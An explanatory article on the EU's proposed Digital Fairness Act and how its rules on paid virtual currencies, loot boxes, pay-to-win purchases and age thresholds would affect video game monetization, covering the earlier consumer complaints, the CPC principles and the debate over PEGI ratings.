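# Video game monetization and in-game currencies under the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

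## What the Commission proposed and how games sell virtual goods

The Digital Fairness Act is a proposed European Union law on how businesses may treat consumers, both in shops and online. The European Commission, the EU body that drafts new laws, presented it on 11 November 2026. Henna Virkkunen, an Executive Vice-President of the Commission, and Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, introduced it together, according to the European Commission's *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions and must agree on a text before the proposal can become law and require changes to games.

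The EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission gives the directive's age as one reason for a new law, because its framework dates from a market without in-app purchases, influencer marketing or subscription-based digital services. The Act would repeal the directive and carry its substance over into a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. It would also add a chapter on digital practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, in *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), counted nearly twenty new obligations in that chapter, including some on influencer advertising and personalised pricing.

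Only a few of them concern games. But Steininger (2026) wrote in *Digital Fairness Act*, a report for the trade magazine GamesMarket, that the Act would heavily regulate the core of the free-to-play business. The reason is how these games make money.

### From download to second purchase

A free-to-play game costs nothing to start, and the publisher earns money from advertising and in-game purchases. Another copy of a digital outfit costs almost nothing to produce, so the publisher can afford to let most people play without buying anything, as long as enough of the others buy often.

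Most people play without buying anything. Ilkka Paananen, the chief executive of Supercell, the Finnish studio behind *Clash of Clans*, said that around 95% of its monthly players play for free, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026). All the purchase revenue therefore comes from about one player in twenty. If a game with that ratio earned an average of €1 a month per player from purchases, its average payer would be spending €20. But the 95% figure is monthly, and somebody who buys once a year counts as a free player in the other eleven months, so the share of players who ever pay is probably higher than 5%.

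The industry calls its heaviest spenders "whales", and the share of a game's revenue that comes from them matters for any rule that limits spending. Supercell's figure does not measure that share, because 95% of a game's players could pay nothing whether every payer spends €20 or a few spend thousands.

Players usually buy an in-game currency and then spend it on virtual goods. The game and prices in this example are invented, but the steps are common. A player installs the game, finishes the tutorial and receives some free gems, which is how the player learns that gems buy things. A few days later, the player has used up the free gems and sees an outfit in the shop for 800 gems. Gems are sold in packs of 500 for €4.99 and 1,200 for €9.99, so the player can't buy exactly 800. Two small packs would give 1,000 gems for €9.98, while the large pack gives 200 more gems for one more cent. The player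 buys the large pack, then the outfit, and has 400 gems left.

Those 400 gems have no use outside the game, and they make the next item look partly paid for. The following week the shop sells a hat for 700 gems. The player is 300 short, and the smallest pack holds 500, so the player spends €4.99 more and has 200 gems left after buying the hat. The player has now spent €14.98, owns two items with a combined price of 1,500 gems, and again has too few gems for most things in the shop.

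The outfit's 800 gems come to €6.66 at the large pack's rate and €7.98 at the small pack's rate, but the player had to pay €9.99 to get it. The shop showed none of these amounts, only the price of 800 gems.

The Act's currency rules address this gap between the price tag and the money. Before the proposal came out, the European consumer organisation BEUC argued that many companies use paid currencies to hide the real cost of purchases, and it asked for a ban on these currencies in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Paananen, by contrast, argues that players buy currency at so many different prices, through bundles and offers, that any euro figure would be a guess.

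### What the shop sells

*Fortnite*, the shooting game by Epic Games, sells several of the usual virtual products. Its currency is the V-Buck. A **currency pack** is a fixed quantity of in-game currency sold for real money, often with extra units in the larger packs. Players can spend V-Bucks on a **cosmetic item**, which changes how a character looks but not how strong it is. Players call an outfit of this kind a skin. They can also use V-Bucks to buy a **battle pass**, a series of rewards that runs for one season. The player pays once and then has to play to unlock the rewards, step by step, before the season ends.

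A **loot box** is a paid item whose contents depend on chance. The best-known example in Europe is the card packs in the Ultimate Team mode of *EA Sports FC*, Electronic Arts' football series. Players buy a pack without knowing which footballers it contains. Games such as *Genshin Impact* sell the chance to draw a particular character, a system known by the Japanese name gacha. The Act covers all of these, along with prize wheels, under the term "paid-for variable reward systems" (Petrov, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*).

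**Pay-to-win** purchases give a player an advantage over others. In Supercell's *Clash Royale*, players fight each other with cards and can pay to get stronger cards sooner. Pay-to-progress purchases are similar, but they speed up or unlock advancement even where there is no opponent to beat. A player of *Clash of Clans* can spend gems to finish a building at once instead of waiting, and a player of King's puzzle game *Candy Crush Saga* can pay for extra moves on a level they are about to fail.

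The categories overlap, which affects how much of a given game the Act would cover. A player can buy an Ultimate Team pack in *EA Sports FC* with a paid currency, the pack's contents are random, and a better footballer helps to win matches. That one purchase could therefore raise questions under the currency, loot box and pay-to-win rules. A *Fortnite* outfit bought from the shop with V-Bucks involves neither chance nor advantage, so mainly the currency rule would apply. These practices are not confined to free games, since *EA Sports FC* sells packs to people who have already paid full price for the game.

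### How much money is involved

Players in Europe spend around $12 billion a year on in-game content, according to The Next Web's *Europe is coming for loot boxes, and the games industry is bracing*. That sum covers far more than loot boxes. The same article cites an S&P research figure of about $23 billion worldwide in 2025 for mechanics based on chance.

The two figures cannot be combined to show how much Europeans spend on loot boxes, because one covers all kinds of content in Europe and the other covers only loot boxes worldwide. Neither separates minors from adults, so they cannot show how much revenue a ban for under-18s would remove. They do show the scale of the business, and the worldwide figure is relevant to a European law because, as The Next Web pointed out, companies tend to change their games globally rather than region by region.

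The Commission expects the Act to save EU consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, Mobilegamer.biz reported. That estimate covers the whole Act, including money that people now lose on subscriptions they do not want, and is not a forecast of what game publishers would lose.

### The game rules in outline

Some of the rules would protect every player, whatever their age:

- Article 10: traders, the legal term for businesses dealing with consumers, could not run online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate people.
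- Article 14: a game would have to show the real-money value of items priced in paid virtual currency.
- Article 15: a game with loot boxes would have to show the odds and let players switch the boxes off.
- Article 17: players could switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use.

Others would apply only to minors, meaning people under 18:

- Article 14: paid virtual currency would be off by default, and only a parent or guardian could approve turning it on.
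- Article 15: traders could not offer loot boxes to minors.
- Article 16: traders could not offer pay-to-win or pay-to-progress purchases to minors.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's legal analysis confirms article numbers 10 and 14 from the published text. Numbers 15, 16 and 17 come from the draft leaked on 10 November, as summarised in Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies* (2026). Two days later, Mobilegamer.biz found that the published proposal largely matched the leak. Petrov, writing after publication, described substantially the same rules.

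The stricter rules would apply if a game is directed at minors, or if the company knows with reasonable certainty that a particular player is under 18. Much of the debate about the Act is over how many games would count as directed at minors.

A parent could approve a fifteen-year-old's purchase of in-game currency such as gems, but not of a loot box, because loot boxes would be banned outright for under-18s, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*, a summary for The Next Web.

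Adults, by contrast, would keep access to everything on the list. They could still buy card packs and faster upgrades, with prices in real money, published odds and an option to turn off loot boxes. At the launch, Virkkunen defended this approach as proportionate, saying that many consumers want access to features that capture their attention and that "for adults, we want choice and transparency", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

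### How the press presented it

The Commission's publicity did not lead with games. The one-line summary of the European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) refers to unfair online commercial practices in general, and the accompanying picture shows an older man holding a credit card in front of a laptop.

General newspapers mostly followed that lead. *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor* (Bergt, 2026), in the German daily taz, reported the Act under a headline about less deception and more human service. The article opens with a ban on manipulative design, an off switch for addictive features and clearer labels on influencer advertising. Games do appear in the line under the headline and in the photograph, which shows a boy holding a phone with the game *Hamster Kombat* on it. According to the caption, virtual currencies like the game's must in future be deactivated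 for minors.

That caption shortens the rule in ways that change its meaning. It omits that a parent could turn the currency back on. It refers to virtual currencies in general, but the default would cover only those that players buy with real money. The words "must in future" also present the rule as settled, although Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to it. The Brussels Times likewise reported that the use of virtual coins by minors would be off by default and did not mention parental approval. It called loot boxes a gambling tactic aimed at minors, but the Commission's own term does not include the word "gambling".

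Technology sites gave games more space. The headline at the German site WinFuture, *EU will hart gegen Influencer, Lootboxen, Manipulation etc. vorgehen* (2026), lists loot boxes after influencers and before manipulation, and the introduction mentions plans for clear rules on in-game purchases. Dent's (2026) Engadget headline, *Europe wants to ban 'dark patterns' in apps and loot boxes*, lists dark patterns (interfaces built to mislead or pressure users) before loot boxes, and the full version specifies that the loot box ban is for minors. Stanciuc gave games the most emphasis, writing that "gaming takes the hardest hit" and including both the parental exception and the loot box switch for adults.

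News outlets also quoted different critics of the Act. The Brussels Times quoted three members of the European Parliament, who all wanted more than an option to turn off addictive features. Most of the people Mobilegamer.biz quoted the day after the launch were from the industry, including the heads of Supercell and King, and they complained that the Act goes too far.

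## How EU consumer law dealt with in-game purchases before the proposal

EU consumer law already covers games. The three directives most relevant to in-game purchases, from 1993, 2005 and 2011, deal with contracts and selling methods in general and do not mention gems, skins or loot boxes. Publishers, consumer groups and national authorities disagree about how those rules apply when a player pays with gems.

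### Three general directives

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which the Act would replace, forbids traders from misleading or pressuring consumers in ways likely to change an average consumer's decisions. A trader can mislead by giving a false price or by leaving out price information that a buyer needs. The directive also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Point 28 of the blacklist covers advertising that directly urges children to buy something or to persuade adults to buy it for them. If a game told children to ask their parents for gems, an authority could act without showing that the message had influenced anyone.

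The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 requires traders to give consumers certain information before an online purchase, including the total price and the product's main characteristics. It also gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from the contract, except for digital content they have agreed to receive immediately. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 protects consumers against standard terms that heavily favour the trader, which could include a clause that lets a publisher reduce the value of in-game currency players have already bought.

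Most of these duties apply only if there is a purchase, and in a game with its own currency it is not obvious when the purchase happens. The player in the earlier example paid €9.99 for 1,200 gems and then exchanged 800 of them for an outfit. If the publisher sold only the pack, it met its duty to give the price by showing €9.99. If the exchange was a second purchase, the publisher also had to give the outfit's price, and it is disputed whether "800 gems" is enough.

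Loot boxes raise a similar problem. A trader has to describe the main characteristics of what it sells, but the directive does not specify whether these include the odds of getting a particular item, such as a footballer in a football game.

### What the Fitness Check found

In 2022 the Commission began to examine whether the three directives still protected consumers online. It published its findings on 3 October 2024 in a staff working document known as the Digital Fairness Fitness Check (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission's findings on the digital fairness fitness check*). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission found that the directives were fit for purpose in principle but were becoming less effective against newer practices such as addictive design.

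The law firm Freshfields reported that the Commission's main concerns about games were that virtual currencies may confuse players about actual prices and that loot boxes sell randomly selected items. People and organisations consulted for the study raised more concerns, including paying to win or to skip parts of a game, selling currency in bundles, and "pity timers", which raise a player's chance of winning after many losses, according to another firm, Lewis Silkin. The Commission noted that no EU rules dealt with these features directly.

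It is unclear, for example, whether an authority can act against a feature that keeps people playing even if they buy nothing. Under the 2005 directive, a practice is generally unfair only if it affects a "transactional decision", which plainly includes a decision to buy. In guidance from 2021, the Commission argued that the term also includes a decision to go on using a service, which would cover such a feature. But the directive does not expressly say this, and national rulings have differed, as Wiggin (2024), a law firm that advises media companies, pointed out. A publisher could therefore win in one member state and lose in another over the same feature.

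The Commission put the yearly harm to consumers at €7.9 billion, according to RPC's *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act*. The figure covers online shopping and services of every kind, so it does not show what game currencies cost players.

### The complaint against seven companies

On 12 September 2024, three weeks before the Commission published those findings, BEUC and 22 of its member organisations from 17 countries filed a complaint about in-game currencies. They sent it to the Commission and to the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Network, through which national consumer authorities enforce EU law across borders. BEUC's *Game over* (2024) names seven companies: Activision Blizzard, Electronic Arts, Epic Games, Mojang Studios, Roblox Corporation, Supercell and Ubisoft. Their games include *Fortnite*, *Minecraft* and *Clash of Clans*.

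The complainants mainly alleged that companies use paid currencies to "confuse and disconnect consumers from the real value of their in-game spending", as quoted in PC Gamer's *European consumer organization alleges game companies including Activision, Electronic Arts, Epic*. They concluded that the companies were not fully complying with EU consumer rules, especially towards children.

BEUC's *Consumer groups denounce video games’ manipulative spending tactics* reports that, of 50 of the most-played games of 2023, 21 sold a premium currency, and 8 of those 21 had an age rating of 12 or lower. Age ratings may understate how many children a game reaches. The legal assessment behind the complaint, also titled *Game over*, cites research by the Gambling Health Alliance in which 83% of children and young people played games rated above their age. The Alliance is a campaigning body, and its research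 measures whether children ever play such games, not how much they spend in them.

The complaint had its clearest results in Germany. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, ran a field study of five providers, including Epic Games, Roblox Corporation and Supercell, and brought cease-and-desist proceedings in five cases. Four ended with a declaration in which the company committed to stopping the practice. In the fifth, vzbv sued Roblox. Such declarations can change how a game sells things, but they settle the dispute without a judgment, so the legal question remains open for other publishers.

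The CPC Network does not appear to have announced a joint EU-level case against any of the seven companies named in the complaint. Six months after the complaint, it published general principles for the whole industry and, on the same day, acted against a company the complaint had not named.

BEUC argued in *Monetising Play* that consumer law applies fully to in-game currencies, that member states enforce it too little, and that it has limits that need correcting. The first two points are reasons to enforce existing rules more, and only the third is a reason for a new law.

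### The seven principles of March 2025

The Dutch and Norwegian consumer authorities led the drafting of the principles, according to the European Commission (2025). The principles cover currency that players buy with real money and spend inside a game, but not cryptocurrencies or anything players can only earn by playing. *The Consumer Protection Cooperation Network’s Key Principles on In-game Virtual Currencies* (CPC Network, 2025) treats paying with such a currency as a purchase like any other. On that view, buying the 800-gem outfit is a second purchase, and the publisher must give the player its price in euros.

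Under Principle 1, games should clearly show the price in real money next to the price in virtual currency. The network wanted the real-money price to be calculated without bulk discounts or promotions, and to stay the same for players who had earned some of the currency for free.

An example from BEUC's blog shows why the method of calculation matters. In *Life inside a video game*, Lo and Mora (2026) describe a merchant who sells 45 Gold Coins for €5 or 120 for €10, and a suit of armour that costs 130 coins. They value the armour at €13, but it costs €14.44 at the small pack's rate and €10.83 at the large pack's rate, and the buyer has to spend €15 to get enough coins. If bulk discounts are excluded, the label should presumably show €14.44. But the network also wrote that the price should reflect what the consumer would have to pay "in full", which could mean €15, the cost of three small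 packs.

The network's illustrations do not settle the point. They show a sword priced at 750 units and €5, but 750 units would cost about €9 even at the cheapest rate in the same document's sample shops.

**Principle 2** addresses shops that obscure the price by using several currencies. Lo and Mora's sword costs 2,500 Silver Coins plus 105 Gold Coins, and one Gold Coin buys 100 Silver. The buyer has to work out that the total is 130 Gold Coins before converting it to euros. The network wanted publishers not to mix paid currencies in one game or make players go through several exchanges before they can buy anything.

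**Principle 3** deals with leftover coins. The buyer of the armour paid €15 for 165 coins and had 35 unwanted coins left. The network advised against selling currency only in bundles that do not match item prices, and against preventing players from choosing the exact amount. This is a bolder legal argument than the one about price labels because it rests partly on the directive's articles on aggressive practices. An authority relying on those articles would have to persuade a court that the size of a currency pack can exert undue influence on a buyer.

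Principle 4 applies the information duties of the Consumer Rights Directive when players buy currency and again when they spend it. Each time, players should be able to find out what the item does, who is selling it, what it costs in real money, how payment and delivery work, and what rights they have to withdraw or complain about faults.

Under principle 5, players should be able to return unused currency within 14 days. The network reasoned that currency is not digital content, so a publisher cannot rely on the exception for content supplied immediately. Reed Smith, a law firm, called that assumption questionable. If currency is digital content, a player can lose the right to withdraw by agreeing to receive it immediately.

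Principle 6 covers contract terms and calls for plain language and a fair balance between the two sides. The network listed terms to avoid, including those that let the publisher change a currency's value on its own, remove purchased content unfairly, or ban a player without a way to contest the reason.

**Principle 7**, the broadest, concerns vulnerable players. The network wrote that publishers of any game not intended exclusively for adults should expect a significant part of its players to be under 18. It recommended parental controls with suitable defaults, such as having real-money spending in those games off by default. It added that publishers offering parental controls still have to adapt their other sales practices to their actual players.

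The same principle covers "whales", the players who spend the most. The network considered that they may be vulnerable because they are likely to struggle with impulse control or gambling disorders, and that authorities should judge games built around them more strictly. It cited no study for this link, or for its statement that virtual currencies lead all players to spend more. Some heavy spenders have a gambling problem, but others may be well off, and a publisher cannot distinguish the two groups by how much they spend.

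The industry objected most to the idea that spending in-game currency is a purchase. The European Games Developer Federation warned in *Commission’s Consumer Protection Plans Threaten the Games Industry* that players would have to approve a separate contract in a pop-up window each time they used a currency. The network did not mention pop-ups, but it asked for full information before every such purchase, which seems hard to provide without interrupting play at least sometimes.

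### What legal force the principles have

The principles interpret existing law and create no new duties. The network stated in a footnote that following the principles does not guarantee compliance, that ignoring them is not automatically unlawful, and that they do not bind the national authorities or the Commission. Only the competent authorities and courts can decide whether a particular practice is legal.

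In June 2025 the Commission described the principles more forcefully, as the minimum requirements for virtual currencies under EU consumer law. The principles were not binding, but the authorities who wrote them believed the law already required what they said. A publisher that ignored them would be relying on a court to disagree with the authorities.

PocketGamer.biz's *The Digital Fairness Act consultation, but for actual human beings* reported that many in the industry thought the network had misread the law and gone beyond it. According to Reed Smith, developers and publishers also complained, the day after the principles were published, that the network had not engaged with them during drafting. The Commission held a workshop with stakeholders on 3 June, more than two months after the network had adopted the text.

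Consumer groups were also dissatisfied, but they wanted stricter rules. Lo and Mora wrote that the law was still not clear enough, that companies took advantage of this, and that the Act should contain binding rules that go further than the principles.

### The case against *Star Stable Online*

On 21 March 2025, the day the principles came out, the Commission and the national authorities also announced action against the Swedish company Star Stable Entertainment. In its game, *Star Stable Online*, players ride horses through an online world and race against friends. Euronews (2025) reported that most of the players are children, and that they buy "star coins" with real money to pay for items, some of which give an advantage.

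The authorities made four allegations, listed in Forbrukertilsynet's *National consumer authorities and Commission take action on harmful practices*, from the Norwegian consumer authority:

- The company urged children to buy currency or items, or to persuade adults to buy for them.
- It used time-limited offers to pressure children into buying.
- It did not explain the currency in a way that children could understand, so they spent more than they intended.
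- It did not make sure that influencers promoting the game labelled their advertising and avoided unduly influencing children.

The authorities made these allegations in a "common position", which they can adopt when they reasonably suspect a widespread infringement, according to BDK Advokati's *EU consumer protection authorities address harmful commercial practices affecting children in gaming*. A common position sets out the authorities' shared view and is not a court judgment. Star Stable Entertainment had one month to reply and offer commitments. Neither the Commission nor the national authorities appear to have published what the company offered or how the case ended.

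Even a published outcome would have settled only part of the dispute over in-game currencies. Three of the four allegations concern marketing to children, the area where the 2005 directive is most explicit. The fourth concerns information about star coins, but in a game played mostly by children, so the outcome would have left open whether a shop used mainly by adults must show a price in euros beside every item.

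### Parliament's requests and the public consultation

The European Parliament had asked for action before the complaint. In a January 2023 resolution on consumer protection in online video games, it called on the Commission to look into loot boxes and in-game purchases. In another resolution, in December 2023, it asked for legislation against addictive design and for legal gaps on deceptive interfaces to be closed, according to the Parliament's page on the Digital Fairness Act. Such resolutions put political pressure on the Commission but cannot oblige it to propose a law.

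Parliament's position became stricter in 2025. The Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Consumer Summit 2025* describes a draft report on protecting minors online by Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member. The draft called for the Act to prohibit loot boxes, in-app currencies, and pay-to-win and pay-to-progress purchases in games that minors are likely to play. Parliament adopted a report on the subject that November. The Commission's proposal is less strict about in-app currencies than Schaldemose's draft, since a parent could still approve them.

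Between July and 24 October 2025, the Commission also consulted the public on the planned law. The law firm Osborne Clarke highlighted three of the questions about games, all of which concerned information or player control rather than a ban. The Commission asked whether games should show item prices in real money as well as in paid currency, whether they should disclose more about the odds of loot boxes and card packs, and whether players should be able to turn off features such as virtual currencies and random rewards.

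The Commission received 3,341 responses, the large majority of them from consumers, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission issues responses to digital fairness consultation* (2026) reports that they strongly supported real-money prices and clearer odds. Most also wanted addictive features switched off by default for everyone, but fewer wanted to ban such features for children. In January 2026, the Commission told a parliamentary committee that 70% of respondents across the whole consultation favoured binding EU rules on problems such as deceptive and addictive design, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation*.

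Those results are weak evidence of what Europeans in general want, because people chose whether to take part. The European Commission's summary report, *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), warns that the responses are not a representative sample. More information is also easy to agree to when a question does not mention possible drawbacks. The consultation is better evidence that the Commission was already considering price labels, odds and off switches more than a year before it proposed them.

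### What the Act keeps, leaves out and adds

The Act would make the network's price label compulsory. Petrov reports that it also excludes bulk bonuses and promotions from the calculation, as the network had recommended. The default setting for minors also comes from the principles but is narrower. The network suggested switching off all real-money spending by default in any game not limited to adults, whereas the Act would switch off only paid virtual currency, and only for minors.

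The new currency article, as Petrov and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describe it, does not include the advice on how publishers package their currencies. Neither source mentions a duty to sell exact amounts, match packs to item prices or keep to a single currency. The shop in the earlier example could keep selling gems in packs of 500 and 1,200, as long as it put a euro price on the 800-gem outfit.

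An authority could still challenge those packs under the general ban on unfair practices, which the Act would carry over from the 2005 directive. It could make a similar argument about whales, the players who spend the most. The Act's test of vulnerability would include a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, and a gambling disorder might qualify. But in both cases the authority would have to base its argument on general wording, as it does now. The advice on information before purchase, withdrawal and contract terms is based on the other two directives, which the Act would not repeal.

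The proposed rules on loot boxes and pay-to-win purchases are new, since the principles mention neither. The Act would also change how an authority proves its case on prices. Today the authority has to argue that a price in gems leaves out important information and is likely to change what players buy. Under the Act, any breach of the new digital rules would count as unfair in itself, so the authority would only have to show that the euro price was missing.

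The network held that every game not made exclusively for adults should protect minors. Under the Act, protection for minors would instead depend on whom a game is aimed at or what the company knows about a particular player's age.

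## Which players and which games the rules for minors would reach

The Act's rules for minors would apply when a game is directed at minors or when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a particular player is under 18. Petrov gives the same test for Articles 14, 15 and 16, which cover paid virtual currency, loot boxes and pay-to-win purchases.

A publisher could determine whether a game is "directed at minors" without knowing the age of any player, because the test applies to the game as a whole. If a game is for adults, its publisher would have to apply the rules for minors only to individual players it knows with "reasonable certainty" to be under 18.

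The phrase "reasonable certainty" already appears in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That law bars platforms from showing a user advertising based on profiling once they are aware with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, proposed the same threshold for an advertising ban covering all online traders, nine months before the Commission presented its text.

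The Digital Services Act does not define what it means to be "aware with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. A date of birth entered at registration or a console account that a parent set up for a child should normally be enough. An email from a father asking for a refund of his daughter's gems would also be strong evidence. A childish username or a high voice in team chat probably would not be enough, because many adults have one or the other.

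The three articles may not be worded identically. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes Article 14 as covering products "directed at or known to be used by minors". Read literally, that phrase would apply the currency rule to a game whose publisher knows from a survey that teenagers play it, even if the publisher doesn't know which accounts are theirs. A test based on what the publisher knows about each player would not cover that game. But the phrase is a lawyer's summary, and Petrov found one test for all three articles, so the difference may come only from the blog's paraphrase.

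It is less clear how the rules would treat adults who play a game directed at minors. Article 15 of the leaked draft provides that companies "shall not offer paid-for variable reward systems to minors", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026). Under that wording, a publisher could presumably keep selling loot boxes to players it had confirmed were adults, but would have to treat everyone else as a possible minor. A stricter authority might argue that a game directed at minors may not contain paid loot boxes at all. Virkkunen's promise of choice for adults fits the first reading better. Petrov reports that, according to the trade site Game Developer, the text also does not specify how a game with both adult and teenage players should handle purchases needed to progress.

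### What could serve as evidence

According to Petrov, authorities could use a game's age rating, account data and marketing to establish whom it targets. These kinds of evidence differ a good deal in what they can prove.

An age rating is public and easy to look up, but it shows which ages a game is suitable for, not who plays it. Account data covers the actual players but is unreliable, because a twelve-year-old can enter 1990 as a year of birth and some mobile games never ask. Marketing shows whom the publisher hoped to attract. A studio that pays child influencers to promote its game and sells matching school bags will struggle to argue that the game was meant for adults.

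The rules for minors would clearly apply to some games, such as *Star Stable Online*, a horse-riding game whose players are mostly children. It would be harder to decide whether they apply to games that appeal to everybody.

Mobilegamer.biz reported that under the leaked draft's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose), minors would count as a significant part of a game's audience if they made up at least 25% of it. The figure is known only from the leak. Petrov does not mention it in describing the published proposal, so it is uncertain whether the Commission kept it.

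Even a confirmed threshold would need a method of counting. If a game has a million monthly players and 240,000 of them are under 18, minors make up 24% of the audience, just below the threshold. If 30,000 more children start playing in the summer holidays and nobody leaves, the share rises to 26%. The share would also change if the publisher counted only paying players, or hours played, or only players in the EU. A publisher that does not ask for ages could only estimate any of these shares.

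### PEGI and its change of June 2026

PEGI (Pan European Game Information) is the age-rating system for games in most of Europe. Its ratings are 3, 7, 12, 16 and 18, and each is the lowest age for which PEGI considers a game suitable. Germany has its own system, the USK, with ratings of 0, 6, 12, 16 and 18.

PEGI has traditionally based its age ratings on content such as violence, bad language, sex and gambling, not on a game's difficulty or appeal. A chess program with nothing frightening in it can therefore get a PEGI 3, even though few three-year-olds play chess.

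Until June 2026, how a game made its money did not affect its PEGI age rating either. Publishers have had to disclose in-game purchases through PEGI since 2018, and paid random items specifically since 2020, but a game could carry both notices and still be rated 3. Games that sell paid random items, such as loot boxes, virtual card packs and gacha systems, now get a PEGI 16 by default, according to Osborne Clarke's *Games and interactive entertainment*. Petrov reports that *EA Sports FC* consequently went from PEGI 3 to PEGI 16, although its gameplay had not changed.

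### Whether a rating below 18 is enough

Video Games Europe, which represents large publishers, and the European Games Developer Federation (EGDF) argue that the Act would in practice treat every game rated below PEGI 18 as directed at children. The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) presents this as settled and calls it "the PEGI 18 trap". Its author, Brian Baglow, writes that because ratings indicate suitability rather than target audience, studios would have to either remove standard commercial features for everyone or lock under-18s out of games that are appropriate for them.

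According to the draft's leaked recitals, a game could count as aimed at minors if its age rating makes it suitable for under-18s. Every PEGI rating except 18 is suitable for at least some minors, so this passage, read alone, could cover every game rated below 18, as the industry fears.

But a game "could" count as aimed at minors on that basis, and other evidence can outweigh the rating. If a rating below 18 were always enough, there would be little reason to consider account data or marketing, or to set a 25% threshold, except for games rated 18. Recitals also guide the interpretation of a law's articles and cannot create obligations of their own. The better reading is therefore that a rating below 18 would count against a publisher without deciding the matter.

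That might not reassure a publisher's lawyers. In their 2025 principles, the national authorities already assume that minors play any game not made exclusively for adults. An authority with that view would probably start from the rating and expect the publisher to produce evidence of an adult audience. A small studio without such evidence might follow the stricter reading because it is safer. The Scottish Games Network expects the European Parliament to debate how the Act uses PEGI ratings. A sentence confirming that a rating alone is never sufficient would remove most of the doubt.

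If the industry's reading is right, the ban on selling loot boxes to minors would apply to any game rated below 18. Petrov points out that this would include games rated PEGI 16, the rating a game now receives for selling loot boxes. Petrov concludes that a publisher wanting to keep selling card packs in the EU would in practice need a PEGI 18 rating.

The problem is real, but it predates the 2026 change. *EA Sports FC* was already rated below 18 when it was PEGI 3, so under the industry's reading, the rules would have covered it then too. They would still cover it at PEGI 16. A publisher also cannot simply choose an 18 rating, because PEGI assigns ratings by its own criteria. If football games did start to carry an 18, parents would have a harder time telling them apart from games with extreme violence.

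If a rating counts as one piece of evidence among several, the new PEGI 16 could help a publisher a little. The previous rating excluded almost nobody, but the new one makes 16- and 17-year-olds the only minors for whom the game is officially suitable.

### Three games

The two readings lead to different results for some games and to the same result for others. The games in these examples are invented.

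A hypothetical puzzle game is rated PEGI 3 but played mostly by adults. The publisher sells gems and extra moves, and its advertising shows commuters and grandparents. According to a survey, 8% of players are under 18. On the industry's reading, the PEGI 3 rating is enough to make the game directed at minors. If the rating is only evidence, the survey and the advertising should outweigh it, and the publisher would have to apply the rules for minors only to players it knows are under 18.

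The dispute matters most for games like this one. If the game counted as directed at minors, a 45-year-old might have to confirm her age before buying five extra moves on a level, and some players would close the game instead. The publisher's position also depends heavily on that survey. Without it, and with no dates of birth on file, the rating would be the main evidence of who plays.

On the industry's reading, the publisher of a PEGI 16 football game could not offer card packs to minors, and a careful look at the evidence might well lead to the same conclusion. Football appeals to children, and earlier editions of this game carried a PEGI 3 rating, so many players may have started at nine or ten. If account data showed that 30% of the players were under 18, the game would be above the leaked threshold whatever its rating. The publisher's best argument would be that its audience is adult,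 for example because most players grew up with the series and kept buying it.

If the argument succeeded, the publisher would still have to stop selling packs to each player it knew to be a minor. A sixteen-year-old who had given their real date of birth could play the game, as its PEGI rating allows, but could not buy its packs.

Almost everyone would agree that a PEGI 18 shooter is not directed at minors, unless its marketing or audience figures showed otherwise. But if a player registered with a birth date in 2011, the publisher knows he is 15 and would have to apply all the rules for minors to his account. The game would not change for his adult teammates.

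If he had entered 1990 as his birth year instead, the publisher would have no reason to treat him as a minor until it learned otherwise. The rules would then protect him less than a friend of the same age who entered the true year. A PEGI rating is mainly advice to parents, and children do play games rated above their age. Rules on purchases by minors that left out games rated 18 would therefore miss players who need them, such as a 15-year-old playing one of those games.

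### Age checks and the KIDS Act

Petrov reports that traders would not have to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog confirms that the articles on personalised advertising and pricing contain such a clause. It concludes that the clause and the "reasonable certainty" threshold together make those bans narrower than the headlines suggest.

The effect on games would be more mixed. A publisher that doesn't ask for dates of birth would have fewer individual players it must protect as minors, because it knows less about their ages, and this gives it a reason not to ask. But if a game is directed at minors, the rules would apply whether or not the publisher knows anyone's age. The publisher might then need proof of age from adult players to keep selling to them, which would give it a reason to ask.

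Before writing the proposal, the Commission considered a stricter rule. According to Osborne Clarke, it asked in its consultation whether products that are accessible to minors and contain certain commercial practices should have to use age verification or age estimation. Verification relies on a document or digital identity, while estimation infers age, for instance from a facial photograph. CERRE recommended that the Act refer to the existing guidelines on age checks under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. The Commission instead left age checks to a separate proposal, the KIDS Act, which it presented in September 2026.

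The KIDS Act would introduce age restrictions and require digital platforms, AI chatbots and other online services to build safety into their design, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). Steininger reported in *EU Kids Act* (2026) that the act would also change a good deal for online games and place the burden of proof for child protection on providers. He thought the consequences for the games industry might still be limited, because the Commission had named PEGI as a benchmark.

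A publisher could point to a game's PEGI rating under the KIDS Act as a sign that it takes child protection seriously, while an authority could use the same rating under the Digital Fairness Act as evidence that the game targets children.

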